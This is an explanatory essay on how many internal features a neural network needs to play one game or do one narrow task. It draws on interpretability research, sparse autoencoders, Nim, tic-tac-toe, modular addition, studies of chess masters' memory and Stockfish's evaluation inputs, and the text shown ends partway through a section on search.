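# How many features does a single game or task require?

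## What is being counted

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents internally and can use. An image classifier may have a feature for curved edges, and a network that plays chess may have one for an enemy knight. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, build their explanations out of features, so the number of features in a network roughly indicates how much there is to explain. Large language models appear to have an enormous number of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes methods that recover millions of features from such models.

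Researchers disagree about whether a network that plays a single game needs only a few features, and about whether that question has a definite answer. A small number seems plausible because the game itself is limited. A chess board, for example, has 64 squares and twelve kinds of piece (six for each side), and the network receives no input from outside the game.

### Raw state and derived features

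In one chess position, White has a king on g1, a rook on f1, a bishop on b5 and a knight on d5. Black has a king on e8, a rook on a8, a knight on c6 and pawns on a7 and b7, and it is White's move. These facts, which the input gives directly, are the raw state. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) turns such facts into yes-or-no properties, one for each kind of piece on each square, which makes 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 for chess. Nine of them are true in this position, one for each piece on the board.

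A player sees more than that on the board. The bishop on b5 pins the knight on c6, which can't legally move because that would expose the king behind it to the bishop. White's knight can jump to c7, where it attacks the king and rook at the same time (a fork) and can take the rook next. Black's king is also weak, because it has no pawns in front of it and White's pieces leave it only two safe neighbouring squares, d7 and d8.

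The pin, the fork and the weak king are derived features, which a player or a network has to compute from the raw state. Each depends on more than one piece. The pin needs the bishop, knight and king on one diagonal, and a pawn on d7 would remove it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on how networks lose what they have learned, defines a feature as a "specific, often highly non-linear, pattern in the input data" that a layer encodes. Non-linear here means that adding up the contributions of individual pieces will not produce the pattern.

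Whether a feature is raw or derived depends on the input format. The chess networks that Karvonen and colleagues studied receive games as lists of moves, so they have to compute even "knight on c6". Other chess networks receive the position square by square. The simplest way to compare counts is to treat the board as raw state in both cases.

### Directions, and how they overlap

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in that space. If a position contains a pin, the network adds some amount of the pin direction, and the activation is roughly the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Barez and colleagues also require that pushing the activation along a feature's direction change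 the behaviour that goes with that feature. They treat the single-direction assumption as a useful approximation, since researchers have found features that no single direction captures.

The number of features depends on what "feature" means. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word both for a component inside the model and for the property of the input that the component stands for. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property the content. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) has a longer list of meanings, including directions, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes in a circuit. Counting vehicles can give a different total from counting contents. In their analysis of the chess program Leela Chess Zero's network, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level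 Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) list two components, in layers 7 and 8, that are both described as the squares the player's own bishop can reach. Those are two vehicles with the same content, so they could be counted as one feature or two.

If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 512 dimensions could hold at most 512 features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

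*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to show how a layer with two dimensions can store three features. Red is represented by the direction (1, 0), green by (−1/2, √3/2) and blue by (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. Any one colour, or any mixture of two, lands on its own point, but a mixture of all three can land on the same point as another colour. For example, a dark red with red, green and blue strengths of (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths of (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0), so no later layer can distinguish them.

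Putting more feature directions in the same plane increases interference. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, arranges five features as a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. When two neighbours are both active at strength 1, projecting onto the first feature's direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the second feature contributes 0.31.

Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, therefore distinguish the total number of features from the number a single input can need. In chess, there are 768 placement properties, but at most 32 apply to any position because no position has more than 32 pieces. A claim that a chess network uses "few features" could therefore be true of the number needed for one position but badly wrong about the total.

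Under sparsity, large spaces have a great deal of room. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension, and Levine cites a classical result by which about s·log(m/s) dimensions, up to a constant factor, are enough to store and read back s active features out of m possible ones. The total m enters only through a logarithm. It follows that nobody can read a feature count off the size of a layer. The chess network of Karvonen and colleagues has 512 dimensions, fewer than the 768 placement properties, and that is before any pins or forks. (Superposition is still a hypothesis about real networks. Barez and colleagues note that neurons which respond to several unrelated things, the usual evidence for it, can arise without it.)

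### How researchers extract features

Researchers have to infer the directions from a large sample of activations. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary.

An activation x goes into an encoder, which multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets the negative results to zero. Out comes a much longer list, z. Each position in z is a latent, and for any given input nearly all of them should be zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Wz + b, where each column of W is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts encoder and decoder to make this quantity small on average:

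‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the strengths of the latents, so every active latent increases the loss, and the researcher sets the size of this penalty through λ. With a high λ, the SAE uses fewer latents and reconstructs the activation less accurately. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries of z.

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce the output of one of the network's computing blocks from that block's input. Its latents therefore describe a step of computation, while an SAE's latents describe what the network has stored at one point. This makes transcoders attractive for studying derived features such as a pin, where the step of interest is the one from piece placements to the pin.

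Researchers choose the number of latents, called the dictionary width, before training. Karvonen and colleagues gave their SAEs 4,096 or 8,192 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the dimension of the layer, and neither figure is derived from chess or Othello. Latents that activate at least sometimes are live, and the rest are dead. According to Barez and colleagues, 10 to 50 percent of the latents in a badly tuned SAE can be dead. In practice, people also disregard latents that activate very rarely, and the survey gives 0.01 percent of inputs as one possible cut-off. That is risky in a game, because a real tactic might appear in only one position out of 20,000.

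Even a live latent may not be a feature of the network. Karvonen and colleagues found latents that responded to a knight on f3 or to a pin. They also found many that tracked surface details of the move notation, and others that represented a whole configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. That last latent could be a single feature or two that the dictionary has combined. Levine worries more generally that an SAE may miss the features the network uses and only supply its own convenient set of axes for describing the activations.

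### Three different numbers

"How many features does chess require?" can mean at least three things.

The required count is the fewest features a given kind of system needs to do the task to a stated standard. It depends heavily on the kind of system. A program with unlimited time could play perfect chess from the raw state and the rules alone by searching every line to the end, but a network that must answer in a single pass needs the useful patterns built in.

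The learned count is the number of features that a particular trained network represents. Ordinary training does not force it down to the required count. A network may store the same fact in several layers, or represent information that never affects its choice of move.

The recovered count is the number of latents that a particular extraction method finds. It can be too low because the dictionary misses some features. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, could read the board from their networks more accurately with simple classifiers, one for each property, than with SAE latents. The count can also be too high if an oversized dictionary splits one feature across several latents. It can never exceed the dictionary's width, which the researcher chooses.

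Much of the disagreement over narrow networks comes from switching between these numbers without saying so. Predicting that a network will be easy to interpret because the board has only 64 squares treats the required count as a guide to the recovered one, and ignores the network that training actually produced. The opposite mistake is to infer the required count from the size of a dictionary. *Chessformer* (2026), which presents a transformer design for chess, has 8,192 transcoder features, most of them apparently interpretable. But 8,192 is 2 to the power of 13, almost certainly a width chosen before training, so it isn't evidence that chess requires that many features.

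### Two choices behind every count

Even with the three numbers separated, a count depends on whether the same pattern on two squares is one feature or two, and the architecture can affect the answer. Leela Chess Zero represents the board as 64 activation vectors, one per square, and a single dictionary covers all of them. One latent in the analysis by Lin and colleagues is active wherever an enemy knight stands, and they record the location by writing the square after the latent's number. Counted this way, twelve latents would cover every piece placement. Karvonen and colleagues' network reads game transcripts and has to fit the whole board into one vector, so a knight on f3 and a knight on e5 need different directions, and covering the same placements takes 768 directions (12 × 64).

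Researchers' own lists are inconsistent about how finely to divide a property. Karvonen and colleagues' catalogue of strategic properties has one entry for "there is a pin on the board" but 64 entries for squares under threat. Splitting the pin by square and by the kind of piece pinned would turn one entry into 304 (four kinds of piece on 64 squares, plus pawns on the 48 squares they can occupy). Neither count is wrong, but sometimes evidence from the network partly settles how to count. For example, one SAE latent responded to a knight on e2 with Black to move and to a knight on e7 with White to move, which are the same situation seen from opposite sides of the board. The two patterns seem to share a direction, so counting them twice would be hard to defend.

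The other choice is the standard of performance, which could be legal moves, good moves or perfect play. If it were Black's turn in the position above, a network that only had to produce legal moves would need to represent the pin, because the pinned knight may not move, but it could ignore the threatened fork. To play good moves, it would also need to represent the fork and judge roughly how weak the king is. Perfect play would also require features for the exceptions to rules of thumb, even rules that hold 99 times in 100. Training data can set the standard without anybody stating it. Karvonen and colleagues used an Othello network that had learned from random legal games, so they left strategic properties out of its catalogue. A small count for that network is therefore weak evidence of how many features it takes to play Othello well.

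There are four positions on how many features a single game or task requires. The first is that a closed domain contains a limited number of useful distinctions, so a network that plays one game needs few features and should be easy to interpret. The second is that strong play depends on so many patterns, tactics and rules of thumb that even one small board requires a very large number of features. The third is that the number has no definite value, because a larger dictionary splits old latents into finer ones and adds new ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the evidence for this position. The fourth, which Peng and colleagues defend, is that under certain conditions a network's activations are built from one definite set of features, and larger dictionaries recover more of it.

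## The case that a bounded domain needs few features

The argument for a small number is that a single game contains little. It has finitely many inputs, and no fact from outside the game can change which move is best. Many differences between positions also don't affect play. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions, but only 765 if rotations and reflections of the same board count once. Some tasks also have exact solutions that fit in a sentence or two, so a network that had found one would contain very little to explain.

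Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, give a cautious version of this view. They suggest that narrow systems may "be easier to understand mechanistically" than general ones, and they observe that today's best coding models also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking. A model without that knowledge would plausibly have fewer features, but it could still have many, because general models have a very large number. Michaud and colleagues don't claim that a narrow model would have few features. The best examples for that stronger claim are tasks with short solutions.

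### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number of counters, but only from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Suppose the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5 counters, which are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. In Nim, the binary exclusive-or of these numbers is called the nim-sum. It has a 1 in each column that contains an odd number of 1s and a 0 in each of the others, so here it is 010, or 2.

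If the nim-sum isn't zero, the player to move can win by making it zero. The player finds the move by taking the exclusive-or of the nim-sum with each heap and looking for a result smaller than the heap. Here 3 becomes 1, while 4 would become 6 and 5 would become 7, so the only winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1. That leaves 1, 4 and 5, with a nim-sum of zero. The opponent's next move changes exactly one heap, which alters at least one column, so the nim-sum is no longer zero and the first player can make it zero again. An empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero eventually takes the last counter.

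One derived feature, the nim-sum, is therefore enough for perfect play with any number of heaps. If the nim-sum is zero, every move loses against correct play, so the choice doesn't matter. The number of features still depends on how they are counted, since the nim-sum can be treated as one number or as three yes-or-no properties, one for each binary column.

The size of the system also depends on how it computes the feature. With 20 heaps, a single column has 20 binary digits. If each unit in a network could recognise only one exact pattern of digits, the network would need 524,288 units, one for every pattern with an odd number of 1s. With units that count ("at least one 1", "at least two", and so on), 20 are enough, because adding their outputs with alternating signs gives 1 for an odd number of 1s and 0 for an even number. A system that reads the heaps one after another needs only one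 stored bit, which it flips whenever it reads a 1.

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proves a general limit of this kind. A family of networks cannot choose winning moves on boards of every size from the current position alone if it has a fixed number of layers, a number of units that grows only polynomially with the board, and weights and thresholds confined to a fixed, bounded scale. The theorem shows that "one feature" is the required count for some systems and badly wrong for others. It doesn't show that ordinary networks must fail, because, as Riis points out, they aren't confined in this way.

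### Tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, eight winning lines and no neat formula, but a short ordered list of rules is enough for perfect play. In Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 program, the player uses the first of these that applies:

1. Complete a line of three.
2. Block a line that the opponent could complete.
3. Make a fork, which is two open lines of two at once.
4. Stop the opponent from making a fork.
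5. Take the centre.
6. Take the corner opposite one that the opponent holds.
7. Take any empty corner.
8. Take any empty side.

These rules need roughly 50 derived features. For each of the eight lines and each player, one feature can represent "two marks and an empty square" and another "one mark and two empty squares", which makes 32. A player can fork on any empty square where two lines of the second kind cross, so one fork feature for each of the nine squares and each player adds 18. The last four rules can be applied almost directly from the raw state.

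Rule 4 has a complication, though. Suppose X holds two opposite corners and O holds the centre. X can fork at either remaining corner. If O takes one of them, X takes the other, which blocks O's line and makes a fork in the same move. O has to play a side instead, making two in a row and forcing X to block. So the system also needs a way to handle two possible forks at once, either with more features or by looking a move ahead. Even so, the total number of features is probably in the dozens.

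This list is an estimate of what a system requires. A network trained on tic-tac-toe might do something else, and that is hard to check. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) uses SAEs to study language models that learned the game through reinforcement learning. The game suits this purpose because researchers can define its symmetry and strategy exactly. The SAEs were trained on general text rather than tic-tac-toe activations, because earlier work had found that dictionaries trained on narrow data can look clean while reflecting the data instead of the model. That option isn't available for a network that has seen only tic-tac-toe boards, so a small, tidy dictionary from such a network could just reflect how little data there was.

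### Modular addition

Modular addition is the task where researchers know the most about what trained networks use. The network receives two numbers, a and b, from 0 to n − 1, and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by n. With n = 12, for example, 10 + 4 gives 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a few shared wave-like features can represent the whole table of n × n answers, even though its entries look separate.

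In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how small transformers do this. For some whole number k, called a frequency, the network places each input on a circle, with a at the angle 2πka/n. It then combines the angles for a and b, and gives each candidate answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The network adds the scores from several frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

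One frequency can be enough in principle, but the correct answer then scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. With n = 31 and frequency k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.98. If the network adds the scores for frequencies 1, 5 and 6, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores about 1.86, because an answer that nearly fits one frequency fits the others badly.

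Some of the best evidence for the few-features view comes from modular addition. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. Suppose the frequencies are random and the correct answer must have at least an even chance of leading every wrong one by more than a tenth of the top score. Their formula then gives four frequencies for n = 59 and eight for n = 5,900, although the addition table is 10,000 times as large.

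Trained networks often use more frequencies than they need. Nanda and colleagues' transformers used three to eight, but McCracken and colleagues report that a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding (a learned list of numbers for each input) uses all of the roughly n/2 that exist. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Other simple networks also use every frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), 512 neurons trained with n = 23 cover all 11 available frequencies, and in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), 1,024 neurons trained with n = 15 spread almost evenly over every frequency. Using them all gives the largest possible margin, so training can favor this even when fewer frequencies would produce correct answers.

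The number of features a network needs for a task also depends on the learning rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts how many frequencies a network needs to keep 95 percent of its accuracy when n = 31. On the same task, networks needed an average of 6.7 frequencies after ordinary training by backpropagation and 9.3 under a different rule.

The number of features also depends on what is counted. A frequency describes a position on a circle, which takes two dimensions, so five frequencies could be five features or ten directions. Training also doesn't always produce neurons with one frequency each. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) constructs a case in which a single neuron doesn't settle on one. Neither point weakens the few-features view much, because even the network that uses all 11 frequencies is handling a table of 529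 entries.

### Why a finite domain is not enough

The finite input limits how many features a game needs, but that limit is too high to explain these short solutions. If a game has S positions, S features are always enough, because a lookup table needs at most one for each position ("the board is exactly this one"). In tic-tac-toe the limit is 5,478, about a hundred times the length of the list above. In chess it is far too large to be useful.

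Finiteness doesn't limit the possible features much either. A yes-or-no feature is defined by the positions in which it is true, so S positions allow 2 to the power S different features. For tic-tac-toe, which has 5,478 positions, that number has 1,650 digits. Almost none of these features have short descriptions. Listing the answer for every position takes 5,478 bits, and a counting argument shows that fewer than one feature in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter. Nim's winning positions and Othello's legal moves are rare exceptions because of those games' particular rules.

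A low feature count is informative only if the system needs little computation to get each feature from the ones before it, and a finite set of positions doesn't guarantee that. A defender of low counts might argue that most features of a position are irrelevant because the player only has to choose a move. All tic-tac-toe positions could then be sorted into nine groups by the best square to play, and nine features would be enough. The same method works for chess, with one feature for each possible move, but nobody would accept "knight to c7 is best here" as an explanation of how a network plays, because all the difficulty is in computing that feature.

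So the few-features argument needs a short solution, built from steps that the network can carry out. The network also has to learn it.

### Short solutions that networks fail to learn

Nim is the clearest failure. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) built a Nim learner in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. In such a system, a network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, a tree search uses both to choose a move, and the network learns from games the system plays against itself.

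The smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which allow 3,840 positions. After 500 rounds of training, the network correctly identified the winning side in about 90 percent of them. With a sixth heap (46,080 positions) the figure was just over 60 percent. With a seventh (645,120 positions) it was close to 50 percent, no better than chance, even though the rule for winning is the same on all three boards.

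The network made mistakes even on the smallest board. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the nim-sum of the first four is 2, so the winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, leaving 2. The network put 97.4 percent of its probability on taking eight, and the search hadn't corrected the error after more than four million simulations.

In one control experiment, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table on the five-heap board. The table, with thousands of separate entries, chose the best move about twice as often as the network, even though one derived feature solves the game. In another, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds, starting from the same heaps. So the small board can't be what makes a game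 easy to learn. Zhou and Riis attribute the network's trouble with the original game to the difficulty of learning parity (whether a number of 1s is odd or even), which every column of the nim-sum records. They tested only one main kind of network, though, and they accept that a design ignoring the order of the heaps might do better.

In self-play, the learner also has to discover good moves for itself. Riis removed this difficulty by giving networks a million examples from 20-heap Nim (80 percent of them for training), with every winning move labelled. A network that saw only the current position chose a winning move about 8 percent of the time. A network that also saw the previous position, which always had a nim-sum of zero, eventually got more than 99.9 percent right. Its task was easier because only one heap had changed, and the exclusive-or of that heap's old and new sizes is the current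 nim-sum. The network could therefore work out the nim-sum from one heap instead of 20, and needed the other 19 only to find one it could reduce to return the nim-sum to zero.

This was a single training run, but its errors bear on the count. Partway through, the better network got about 54 percent of positions right, and nearly all its wrong moves differed from a correct change only in the lowest binary digit. At least in its behaviour, the network had learned the nim-sum as several features, with one arriving late. (Riis didn't examine the network's internal activations.)

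Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, found a similar gap in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, a player picks a square from a grid and removes it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On square boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left one, which leaves only the top row and left column, and then copying each of the opponent's moves from one onto the other. In sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the AlphaZero-style learner matched a perfect solver on every winning turn. Nobody has a comparably simple rule for rectangular boards in general. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, the learner's opening move was a mistake in all 60 test games on each board.

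Adding one column barely changes the size of the domain, so the contrast fits the idea that short solutions matter more than small boards. But Kong and colleagues also show that poor training signals can hide what a network is able to learn. When they added the solver's best moves to the training, the learner played all 60 games on the 10×11 board without a mistake, and 34 of 60 on the 9×10 board. Connect Four stayed at 0 of 60, although the share of moves that matched the solver rose from 79 to 85 percent. Better signals aren't always enough, since Riis's one-position network had perfect labels and still failed.

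Training only on a narrow task can prevent a network from finding a short solution. Michaud and colleagues trained networks to compute the parity of 16 binary digits, the same calculation as one column of the nim-sum with 16 heaps. Of 40 networks trained only on that task, none had learned it after two billion examples. When the training data also included four easier tasks, each the parity of a different four of the 16 digits, 27 of 40 succeeded. The networks probably learned the four small parities first and then combined them, so the wider training supplied the intermediate features that the narrow task needed. Michaud and colleagues describe their task as fairly contrived and note that many specialised systems learn perfectly well from data in their own domain.

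## The case that strong play needs many derived features

Nobody has found a single feature that decides chess positions the way the nim-sum decides Nim. A player has to judge most positions long before the game ends, using signs such as an exposed king or a pinned knight, and every such sign has exceptions. The argument for a large feature count is that combinations of these signs change which move is best, and that a player who misses enough of them loses games.

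The number of combinations rises quickly with the number of pieces in them. Chess has 768 piece placements, but 290,304 ways to put two pieces on different squares, about 72 million ways to place three (the number of pieces in a pin) and about 13 billion ways to place four. Most of these combinations are useless, so the totals are only an upper limit, like the 5,478 entries of a lookup table for tic-tac-toe. Still, a small input leaves room for a great many useful patterns.

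Exceptions matter because a game contains many decisions. Suppose a player's rules of thumb give the right move 99 percent of the time and a game lasts 40 moves. If the errors are independent, the player makes at least one mistake in about a third of games. At 99.9 percent accuracy, that falls to about 4 percent of games. The extra rules needed for this improvement cover rarer and rarer situations, so each adds less than the one before, and the list has no obvious end.

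All of this shows only that the useful patterns could be numerous. Psychologists have tried to find out how many strong players really know.

### Patterns in the memory of chess masters

A chess master who looks at a position from a game for five seconds can put most of the pieces back on an empty board. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that masters remember more than weaker players because they have stored many more chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player recognises as a unit. A typical chunk is a castled king on g1 with pawns on f2, g2 and h2 and a knight on f3.

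Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated the number with a computer program called MAPP. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the program selects a prominent piece and runs the cluster around it through a branching series of tests. If the cluster matches a stored chunk, the program puts a symbol for that chunk in a short-term memory that holds at most seven. It repeats this for other pieces, then decodes the symbols to rebuild the position. Its reconstructions were 73 percent accurate.

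MAPP performed like a good amateur, so the figure for masters had to come from what *Chunks* (Gobet) calls "mathematical extrapolations". These gave a range of 10,000 to 100,000 chunks, which later writers usually reduce to 50,000. *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) compares that figure to the vocabulary of a college-educated person.

The range is so wide partly because recall improves slowly as chunks accumulate. Gobet and Simon ran their own simulation with a simplified version of a newer program, CHREST, which learned up to 70,000 chunks from grandmaster games. The percentage of pieces it recalled closely followed the formula

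recall = a + b · log(number of chunks)

Under the formula, each equal gain in recall multiplies the number of chunks by the same factor. If a tenfold increase in chunks adds 20 percentage points, an error of 10 points in the recall that the model has to match would change the estimate by a factor of about three. In later work with CHREST, Gobet and Simon went up to about 300,000 chunks. Modular addition needed far fewer features, since the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

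These figures estimate how many chunks one kind of system needs for one task, remembering positions. A master may well have chunks that help with recall but not with choosing a move. The estimate is still some of the best evidence that a closed domain can contain tens of thousands of patterns worth knowing, because masters acquired theirs by playing and studying the game.

### Whether a pattern belongs to its squares

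The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that the estimate counts the same patterns many times. If one chunk serves for both White and Black, 50,000 becomes 25,000. If it also serves wherever the pattern stands on the board, the number falls to 2,500, assuming an average of ten locations per pattern. The same choice arose for networks, where a knight on f3 and a knight on e5 can count as one feature or two.

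Gobet and Simon reply that moving a pattern changes what it means. A white bishop on e3 with a pawn on d2 controls nine squares of an otherwise empty board. With the bishop on h7 and the pawn on g6, the bishop controls only one.

Pertti Saariluoma tested players' memory for positions he had cut into quarters. When he swapped two quarters of a position, players remembered the moved quarters even less well than random arrangements of pieces. When he assembled a board from quarters of four different games and left each in its original place, they remembered it about as well as a real position. Familiar pieces on familiar squares were enough for good recall, even when the position as a whole made no sense. Players could have ignored the swapped quarters because they looked wrong, but that can't explain why they remembered the mixed boards well.

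Swapping quarters also breaks the relations between pieces in different quarters. Gobet and Simon therefore used mirror images, which keep every attack and defence. They gave 25 players five seconds to look at each position, which had about 25 pieces. Some positions were unchanged, some had the two sides' places and colours exchanged, some were reflected from left to right, and some had both changes.

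Players at every level recalled chess positions less accurately when the positions were reflected left to right. Masters correctly replaced 77.3 percent of the pieces without the reflection and 62.9 percent with it. The figures were 49.7 and 38.6 percent for experts, and 34.5 and 27.5 percent for strong club players. The average drop was 10.3 percentage points, compared with 11.4 in the CHREST simulation, where every chunk recorded which squares its pieces occupied. Gobet and Simon conclude that chunks are tied to specific squares and that an estimate of 50,000 chunks is not excessive.

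The match is impressive, but a reflection changes direction as well as location. A defender that stood to the left of a piece now stands to its right, so chunks that recorded direction but not location could also produce some of the drop. Gobet and Simon regret that no transformation of the board changes only location. Waters and Gobet, in *Mental Imagery and Chunks*, come closer to separating location from direction. They placed the pieces on the corners where squares meet, which preserves all the relations and directions, and recall was much poorer.

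Holding's point about colour holds up better. Exchanging the two sides made no reliable difference to the players' recall. It lowered the simulation's recall by only about two percentage points, even though the simulation's chunks included colour. An experiment of this size could therefore hardly have shown whether White's castled king and Black's are one chunk or two, so halving the estimate remains reasonable.

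Gobet and Simon also tested two extreme views, that chunks always include location and that they never do. They accept that people may use both kinds. Many specific patterns could also prompt the same general response, such as an attack on the king, so 50,000 patterns might lead to far fewer responses. Their later theory adds templates, which have a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and slots for details that vary. A master would have several thousand templates. Each can cover many positions, so the number of stored items falls as each item becomes more complicated.

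### What programmers wrote by hand

Features can be counted more directly in game programs, because somebody had to list them. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) explains that most classical programs have two parts. A search function looks ahead, and an evaluation function scores each position the search reaches. The features are in the evaluation function, which often just adds up their values.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, had 38 such terms, for things like mobility and control of the centre. It used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. As it played, it replaced terms that contributed little with others from the reserve.

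Even a small part of chess can need dozens of features. In the 1980s, Alen Shapiro worked on endings with a king and rook against a king and a pawn one step from promotion. He used 36 attributes to separate wins from other results, with only four pieces on the board. For king and rook against king and knight, Ross Quinlan used a few dozen attributes to classify whether the knight's side was about to lose. Each ending needed its own attributes, and chess has a great many endings, so a list for the whole game could easily run into the thousands if few attributes carry over.

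Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated positions using thousands of features, usually put at about 8,000. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list "a complex evaluation function" among the reasons for its success. Some of the features are as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, so the total includes raw state as well as derived features. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that the designers at first emphasised search speed. For the later chips they made speed secondary, tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and added terms for the known weaknesses of computer players.

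A list written this way can be too long, because nobody has to prove that each entry is needed, and it can also leave out a great deal. Stockfish, the strongest chess program of recent years, once evaluated positions using chess concepts that experts had written and tuned by hand. In 2020 its developers introduced a neural network that received only basic facts about the position. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports an early gain of more than 80 Elo, the unit of chess ratings. By August 2023, when the developers deleted the old evaluation, it was about 250 Elo weaker than the new one, according to *SF wiki exploration*, a forum copy of the program's documentation. A player with a lead of that size would be expected to score about 81 percent of the points in a match.

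So the experts' concepts were a poor guide to what strong evaluation requires, and the result rules out taking the length of any hand-written list as the number of features required. It doesn't show that the network learned more features than the experts listed, since it might have learned better ones or weighted them better.

### The inputs of Stockfish's network

The "basic facts" that Stockfish's network received were already combinations. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains that each input combined one king's square with the kind and square of one other piece, as in "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f3". The 64 king squares and 640 possibilities for the other piece (ten kinds on 64 squares) give 40,960 inputs, and an unused slot for each king square brought the total to 41,024. The network received every position twice, encoded once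 relative to each king.

Each input has its own learned list of numbers, and the first layer adds up the lists of all the inputs that are true. A knight on f3 can therefore have a very different effect when the king is on g1 than when it is on c1. When a piece other than the king moves, the program only subtracts one list and adds another, which is why it can evaluate positions so fast.

A later version of the input set has 22,528 entries, the product of 32 king squares, 11 kinds of piece and 64 squares. It has half as many king squares because Stockfish flips the board when necessary to keep the king on the same side. Stockfish therefore treats a position and its left-right mirror image as the same, which the masters in Gobet and Simon's experiment could not do. Stockfish can do this because reflection doesn't change a position's value once castling is no longer possible.

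The training code also accommodates both sides of the dispute over location by adding 768 shared inputs, one for each piece placement regardless of where the king stands. It later folds these into the 22,528 inputs. The network can then learn a general value for a knight on f3 and a correction for each king position.

In November 2025 the developers added threat inputs. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), which reproduces their notes on the change, defines a threat input as a pair of pieces on particular squares, where the first piece attacks the square of the second. These are clearly derived features, because whether a bishop on b5 attacks a knight on e8 depends on c6 and d7 being empty. With the older inputs, the network had to compute this itself.

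The notes don't give the number of threat inputs, but the geometry of the board sets an upper limit. A knight has 336 possible attacks, counting every target from every square it can stand on. A bishop has 560, a rook 896, a queen 1,456, a king 420 and a pawn 84. That makes 3,752 attacks for each colour, and multiplying by two colours and twelve kinds of target gives about 90,000. Stockfish's list is shorter because some of these combinations are impossible and the developers left out others.

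The new inputs made the program stronger. On computers with ARM processors, the developers measured a gain of 13.9 ± 1.9 Elo, which means scoring about 52 percent of the points against the previous version. The release notes for Stockfish 18, the first full version to include threat inputs, report a gain of up to 46 Elo over its predecessor, but that figure covers every change in the release.

A gain of 14 Elo is small for such a large addition. In April 2026 the developers added another family of features, for pawns blocked by other pawns. The game results in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026) correspond to a gain of one to three Elo. The argument from exceptions predicts these diminishing gains, but they would also appear if the network had already learned most of what the new inputs provide.

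One short rule, "this piece attacks that one", generates all 90,000 possible threats, so the count doesn't imply 90,000 separate ideas. A network that could apply the rule anywhere on the board might need only one feature for each kind of attacker and target. Stockfish's network instead gives each threat its own list of numbers, because looking up a list is fast. Its input count is therefore stronger evidence about how much a fast evaluator benefits from dividing positions finely than about how many concepts chess contains.

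### Search instead of features

Someone who expects a low count can reply that search makes many features unnecessary. In the earlier position with the fork on c7, a program that searches three half-moves ahead will find the line where the knight jumps, the king moves away and the knight takes the rook. The program only has to count the pieces at the end, so it needs no feature for forks.

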